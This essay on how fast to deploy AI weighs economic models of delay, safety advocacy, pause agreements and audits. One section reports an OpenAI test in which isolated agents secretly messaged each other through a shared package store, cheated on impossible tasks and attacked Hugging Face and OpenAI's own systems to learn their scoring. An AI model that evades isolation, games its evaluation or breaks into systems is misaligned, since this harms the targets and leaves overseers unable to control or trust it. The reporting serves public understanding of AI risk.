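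*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a new technology should spread through an economy when it might turn out to be harmful, and includes learning over time.

Each sector, such as education or banking, can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may follow, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back and suffer the damage from then on. The economists suggest schools as an example, since removing chatbots may be impossible even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

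A sector should switch when

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × the lasting loss from getting stuck.

The right-hand side shrinks as time passes without a disaster, because people become more confident that there won't be one. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20%, and any disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. By the paper's formula, that chance would fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Use should therefore spread slowly at first and speed up later. The new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year.

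If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption in the model for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference to the total. The result holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

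In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. A government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small, which is a much narrower restriction than a general pause.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI, because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Nobody gains by switching early, and under the formula the first sector switches only after about 18 years in the slower case. AI is already useful in many jobs, which would shorten the best delay. The model also breaks down if the technology grows faster than the rate at which people discount the future, because the total benefits become infinite. That rate is 4% in the example, so the example can't be used with Jones's 10% growth.

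Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that society learns about the danger by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that a few early adopters might teach everyone else how to use it safely, in which case some early use would be worth the risk. Gans (2024), who also models how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, notes that uncertain rules can discourage innovation. He cites a study that found patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability.

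Society also survives the disaster in this model. Output falls permanently, but people can still use the old technology in the unaffected sectors. Extinction would leave no sectors to protect, so an argument for caution based on this model applies more directly to disinformation or cyberattacks.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom starts from the opposite worry, that everybody alive will die without a medical revolution. He thinks *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, could bring one, and he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

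The simplest version of his argument is a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose that after a successful launch everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

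(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

With a gain of only 20 years, the limit is 33%. These limits are far above the thresholds in the break-even calculation because they compare AI with a permanent ban, under which everyone now alive loses the benefits. They don't apply to a pause of a year or two.

Bostrom's next model allows a delay. Safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying at 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years. The best delay is

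(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. A result below zero means launching at once. The table applies the formula to a range of cases.

| Safety work reduces the risk by | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
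| 1% a year | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% a year | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety work goes very fast, because the work is soon finished, and usually short when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. A long delay makes sense only when the starting risk is high.

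The formula overstates the harm of waiting. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the real number. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths come towards the end of that time, not evenly across it. With the real death rate of about 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend heavily on the assumption that deaths are spread evenly over time.

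In his model, the best delay grows from 8 months to about two and a half years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. The delay shortens if life after the launch is much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people also shortens it, because they have less to lose by launching and less time to wait.

In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely. He argues that if tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should decide when to deploy it based on the results instead of fixing a date beforehand. This requires them to hold back a valuable product they have already built if the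 tests go badly.

The medical benefit is the least certain input. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would make very long lives possible for everyone, though he accepts that treatments developed by slightly weaker AI would need long trials and then years to reach most people. If the treatments stayed expensive, poor people could face the risk of extinction without benefiting.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the calculation was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not defend this viewpoint as correct on its own, but that it might form part of a better one. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his paper does not support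 any particular policy. But people can easily quote the 97% figure without its assumptions, and few governments face the question it was calculated to answer.

### Counting future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today. He says in the preface that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at reducing the risk of extinction for its own sake, but set it aside. He notes that his 2003 paper on the subject showed that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

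Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. If 130 million people are born each year, about the present number, and humanity lasts another 10,000 years, that is 1.3 trillion people. Counting them lowers the threshold for a year's delay from 0.75 percentage points to less than 0.005, or about one chance in 22,000, even if AI would end nearly all deaths.

The long-term view can justify enormous sacrifices by people now alive for a very small reduction in risk, and many people doubt the view for this reason. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything. People who think the unborn lose nothing can still oppose extinction, because it would kill 8 billion living people, but they should use the higher threshold.

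Delay also endangers future generations, since humanity could die out in some other way while it waits. Damon Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs that danger against the danger of launching. As an invented example, suppose a war or an engineered disease has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a superintelligence would remove this danger. Another year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity should wait nearly 30 years, until the risk is about 1%. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

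Jones found that giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI only makes people richer, caring equally about all generations reduces the acceptable risk to zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation lives longer. The second result doesn't support hurrying, because it compares using AI with never using it. A society that waited ten years for a safer system would still pass on longer lives to nearly all the same generations.

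### How a delay can raise the risk

All these arguments for waiting hold only if delay makes AI safer. Gan's model separates two sources of danger. The first builds up with time, because each month a powerful system runs gives it another chance to do harm. The second comes with each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down prolongs exposure to the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second.

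Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of computing power used to improve AI raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds time near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

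In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because computing power keeps growing and the developer later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. Gan assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, the sudden use of stored-up computing power could cancel the reduction in risk.

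Delay does much better if safety research works. In one of Gan's plans, the developer devotes all its computing power to safety for 12 months, then follows its original schedule a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the danger were scaled down to a 5% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the same plan would leave a chance of roughly 0.3%. That reduction of 4.7 percentage points is about six times the highest break-even threshold for a year's delay.

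This plan needs safety research to be at least 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario. Below 57%, any plan that keeps the monthly risk under his chosen limit takes more than an extra year. Gan says nobody has measured this productivity, and he set the scenario's value to match the AI Futures Project's guess about how much a strict safety regime would help. Evidence that safety work reduces danger would therefore do more to settle the argument about delay than better estimates of AI's benefits.

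The one-year limit is based on how quickly rivals could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competitor could do so in about a year if the leading developers stopped, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also gives about 12 months as the longest the leader can pause alone before its follower overtakes it. A longer pause would give the lead to a developer that had not paused and might be less careful. An agreement between countries could allow a longer pause, but only if each could check that the others had stopped.

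Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to military programmes or to less cooperative countries, and a strong enforcement agency could itself threaten freedom. A temporary pause could also become permanent, as Japan's "temporary" suspension of its HPV vaccine recommendation nearly did. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a one-year pause must reduce the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would end almost all deaths, a 1% chance of the pause becoming a permanent ban would alone raise that threshold by nearly one percentage point.

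## How to conduct AI safety advocacy and build public trust

Delaying AI helps only if researchers use the time to make it safer and somebody ends the delay when it has served its purpose. People who warn about AI can influence both through what they ask for and whose support they seek. They disagree about how much to alarm the public, and some people in the industry think the alarm is the main danger.

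### Four views of public alarm

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. Transformer reports that he thinks safety advocates' best assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. The demands that rally a crowd, such as moratoriums on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. A movement that takes up everyone's complaints might also drop its original concern, the risk of extinction. People with this view fear a repeat of what happened to nuclear power, where public alarm contributed to costly rules that kept changing while plants were half built.

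Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks public anger could slow AI more than any law. In 2023 he predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence might lead people to see AI research as evil. He expected this stigma to drive researchers away, because they could find other well-paid work and aren't used to being hated. Investors would avoid AI companies as many already avoid tobacco, and suppliers, from chip makers to law firms, would refuse their business. Governments would also find it easier to agree on bans, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War.

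Miller offered this as a forecast without saying whether such a backlash would be good, but campaigners for a pause could use it as a plan. So far the evidence is mixed. Americans now dislike AI by wide margins, yet the leading companies are worth many times what they were in 2023. Stigma might also drive out the wrong people, since the researchers who care most about what others think of their work would probably leave first.

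Pause campaigners share Miller's belief that AI companies won't slow down without pressure, and many people inside those companies agree. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for a pause.

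Other advocates want to link extinction risk to worries people already have. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that whichever groups organise will shape the result. He sees job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of one problem: a few billionaires and executives are gathering power without answering to anyone. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to get there. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows that such a coalition can at least agree on a text. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI.

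Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, compares the backlash against AI with the one against nuclear power. He argues that overblown fear stifled nuclear power and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution, and that overblown fear of AI could hurt the many people who would benefit from faster progress. The comparison shows how easily a society overlooks the people harmed by delay. It is weaker as an argument about AI, because the backlash against nuclear power looks like a mistake only once we know that nuclear accidents were rare and limited, and Ng's opponents dispute that the worst AI accident would be limited.

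### Where public anger goes

Leicht and McCoy disagree about whether campaigners can aim public anger at a sensible target. Sometimes they can, as when a 1982 documentary about asbestos led the British government to license asbestos work and lower its dust limits, which addressed the hazard shown in the film. After a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman in San Francisco, California suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating.

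In both cases, a government already had power over the dangerous product. Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops went differently, because the labelling rules it won didn't address the public's deeper objections and farmers didn't plant the crops.

Anger about AI has mostly been directed at data centres, which town councils and state governors can refuse. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found 71% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area and 53% opposed to a nuclear power plant, as Platformer reported. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction that summer.

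None of this changes how a company tests its most powerful systems. If enough towns refused data centers, the shortage of computing power might slow the leading developers, but it would also slow everyone who rents computers, including safety researchers. So the evidence supports, at least for now, Leicht's doubt that the backlash is aimed at the right problem. A campaign that begins with electricity bills will probably win only rules about electricity bills, unless somebody has already drafted a rule about dangerous AI systems and found an official who can enforce it.

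Anger can also turn violent. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media cheered it.

Transformer argues that a movement would make such attacks less likely by giving frightened people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have led to few attacks on oil executives. A critic could reply that few climate campaigners say a handful of named people may kill everyone within a few years. One attack can't show whether campaigning prevents more violence than it provokes, but it is a good reason for campaigners to say often that they oppose violence.

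### Whether officials relax a rule

Leicht's side fears rules that outlive their purpose, and some have. Japan's "temporary" suspension of its active recommendation of the HPV vaccine lasted almost nine years. But after the Asilomar conference, American officials began relaxing their rules on DNA experiments within two years, because a committee had the authority to change them and new evidence to consider. How long a rule lasts seems to depend more on its design than on how frightened people were when officials wrote it.

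Regulation has also sometimes been too weak. Britain hardly enforced its early dust limits for asbestos factories, and the American halt to leaded petrol in the 1920s was only temporary. An advocate who worried only about excessive rules would not have helped in either case.

AI's rapid progress makes both overly strict and weak rules more harmful, so AI rules need more frequent review than the rules in the earlier cases. An overly strict rule that lasts nine years would keep people from a technology that might by then have changed medicine, and a weak rule could fail within months if the systems improve faster than officials can react.

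Quietly advising officials probably produces better-drafted rules, since experts can explain which details matter, but it may not produce any rules at all. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September 2026 and described efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Experts without voter support have little influence over a president who holds that view, even if their proposals are well drafted.

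### Whether a failed warning discredits the next

The recent history of AI warnings doesn't fit very well with the critics' claim that people stop listening after enough false predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a post about neglected safety that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about a million. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, and his post passed 100 million views within days.

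No catastrophe had happened in the meantime, but people listened more than ever. Lichtenberg attributes this to opposition to data centres, which had prepared the audience, and possibly to an availability cascade. He points out that cascades spread both true and false warnings, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma. The break-in by OpenAI's agents that July presumably mattered too, because it gave people something concrete to fear.

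A failed prediction would probably do the most damage among people who haven't made up their minds. When Poortinga and Pidgeon tested good and bad news about genetically modified food, people with firm views mostly interpreted it to fit those views. If officials act on a warning and nothing terrible follows, the public cannot easily tell whether the warning was false or the precautions worked. People know that Frances Kelsey was right to keep thalidomide out of the United States because the drug caused birth defects in countries that sold it. If the whole world held back an AI system, there would be no such comparison, and campaigners should expect others to call them alarmists even if they were right.

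### What silence costs

For years the safety community deliberately kept its discussions private, partly because publicity might set off a race to build the technology it feared. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did help motivate the founding of OpenAI. But staying quiet left the public argument to others. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who spent decades treating public persuasion as a distraction, are now trying to persuade the public.

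Kelsey's case is the best evidence for working quietly, but she had the legal power to refuse the drug. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the federal government to have a similar power over AI models that fail independent safety tests, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes. Until an official has that power, experts working privately can do little more than advise. That favours some public pressure now to create the power, and quieter expert work once it exists.

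The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, blames AI companies for causing the backlash by predicting devastation as a form of advertising and by forcing AI on people who didn't ask for it. By contrast, Coxon wrote in his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private.

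Both accounts could be true of different people. Companies should stop exaggerating if Krugman is right and stop softening their statements if Coxon is right. Either way, the useful test is whether a company's staff and executives say the same thing in public. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Letting a senior employee say this gives outsiders more information than a reassuring press release would.

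### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents, systems that work through a task on their own, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mainly to learn how the test would score them. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

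OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). The company announced the break-in on 21 July and named a second company, Modal Labs, whose systems the agents had also entered. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its main findings.

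OpenAI also let outsiders study what its agents had done, whereas Cruise allowed an outside review only after losing its permits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and published a 91-page report.

OpenAI set the terms, though. It limited the investigation to the period before and during the attack, which excluded earlier incidents from training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

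METR published these terms, so anyone can now criticise them. It also disclosed that it took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. More troublingly, METR's staff knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their findings. An investigator who depends on being invited back has a reason to be gentle, and some critics want AI incidents to have something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

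In Paul Slovic's experiment with news about a nuclear plant, the good news that stood out was a local board with the legal power to close the plant. METR has no such power over OpenAI. Students' ratings of invented news are weak evidence, but they fit the reaction of several readers of METR's report, who praised the investigators but distrusted the arrangement.

### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies under antitrust law, which bars rivals from agreeing not to compete. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

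According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own but object to rivals doing so together. They argue that this would leave customers with worse products than competition would provide. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

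The only clearly legal slowdown is one that a company undertakes alone, and Anthropic expects that to fail. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reprints Anthropic's remark that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

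The suit points to a problem even for honest companies, because a cartel would also want an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Such an agreement would save each company money and protect its position. Outsiders can tell a safety agreement from collusion only if the companies publish what they have agreed to stop, who will check that they comply, and what would end the agreement. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private deals.

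The table sets out how much of each step outsiders can confirm.

| Step in 2026 | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training | That Altman announced it | What stopped, and for how long |
| METR's investigation | Its findings, terms and named investigators | Events outside its scope, and OpenAI's repairs |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Who signed | Whether employers will act on it |
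| Four chief executives' support for slowing down | Their public statements | Whether any company has slowed |
| Coxon's resignation | That he left, and that colleagues backed him | What executives say in private |

Most of the right-hand column concerns what companies do with their computers, which an auditor with access could check. A bill in Congress would require the leading developers to hire licensed auditors. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate for catastrophic risks, while a recent Illinois law has auditors check only that a company follows its own plan. The draft gave nobody the power to make a company take the auditors' advice, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

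Governments can also let ordinary people take part. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The residents' panel on DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an encouraging precedent, but it advised one city on a few laboratories. A global assembly would have no equivalent of a city council to act on its advice, so companies and countries could ignore the pace it set.

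### What campaigners, companies and officials could do

A warning is more useful when it names a specific hazard. The biologists who postponed DNA experiments in 1974 listed the experiments they feared, so other scientists could carry on working. Coxon's post named no specific hazard, and Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that he left readers with no idea what to do. Amodei was more precise. Downes quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could seize control of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Officials can act on that warning by testing whether agents can break out and spread, and holding back any system that can.

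The hazard that frightens people most, losing control of a superintelligence, is harder to specify. Nobody can list the experiments that would lead to it, and a company could obey a short list of banned experiments while doing something just as dangerous that the list omitted. Specific warnings also lose credibility if their dates pass without the predicted harm. If no botnet has appeared by September 2027, people will call Amodei's worry a false alarm, although he said only that such a swarm could be capable of it.

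Anyone who proposes a limit should say what would end it and who decides. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition by the campaign group Ekō, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. That is better than an open-ended ban, but nobody has the job of declaring a consensus, and AI experts are currently split into two camps. The ban could also block the only work that could show the technology is safe, as has happened with geoengineering. A better version would let researchers study dangerous systems under guard and require a named body to publish a decision every few months. A limit that expires on a fixed date would let a company wait it out without doing anything about safety.

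Campaigners should also say what they expect to happen if they succeed. Germans who marched against reactors in 2011 rarely had to explain what would generate the electricity instead, and much of the replacement was coal. An AI pause might shift work to a less careful developer or a military programme, or build up a stock of unused computing power that makes the next advance more sudden. Opponents of regulation should likewise say what will catch dangerous systems if the government doesn't.

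This demand is easy to abuse, because a company can always say that a rival would build the technology anyway. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. A forecast about rivals should come with evidence, such as how far behind they are and whether they have refused to make an agreement.

Companies should publish data on errors and incidents along with the totals needed to compare them. Waymo's safety claims are believable partly because it reports the miles its cars drive as well as their crashes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 1,200 used the message board. That is 6% if the total was 20,000, but a little over 1% if it was 90,000. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and has asked companies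 to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

When reporting is voluntary, companies that report more can get more bad press for it. OpenAI disclosed its own failure in detail, while a company that kept quiet about a similar one would have avoided the bad headlines. AI companies would need a compulsory reporting rule, like the one for driverless car crashes, with one definition of an incident. Reports would still have to leave out details that help attackers, and some companies would use that as an excuse to leave out more.

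It also helps to correct exaggeration on one's own side. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. People who cite nuclear power against the AI backlash have corrections to make too, starting with the larger estimates of lives lost to the nuclear backlash, which depend on reactors that utilities might never have built.

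Companies can also publish dated updates to their own descriptions of incidents. OpenAI updated its description of the July incident, for example by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure if each one is dated, because readers can then see what the company knew and when.

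There is only indirect evidence that correcting errors earns trust. People trust those who seem honest, but in Slovic's experiment bad news affected trust far more than good news, and an admitted error might count as bad news. Corrections also drive away some of a campaign's allies and reach fewer people than the original claim. The best reason to correct errors may be that a campaign that tolerates false claims will eventually ask for the wrong rule.

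Finally, people who take a public position should disclose what they stand to gain. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, that he still holds shares in OpenAI, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. The last point weakened his story, so including it gives readers a little more reason to trust the rest. Company leaders have more to explain. The *Washington Examiner* accuses Amodei of using safety fears to burden competitors, especially those that release their models openly. In the nuclear case, coal and oil companies gained from public fear. AI companies that ask for a strict rule could themselves gain from it if they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

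Readers can use disclosed conflicts of interest to decide where to be careful, but not to decide who is right. Nearly everyone who understands advanced AI has worked for a company that builds it, competes with such a company, or takes money from people who want to stop it. The insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers in 1918 were right that asbestos was dangerous, even though they were protecting their own profits.
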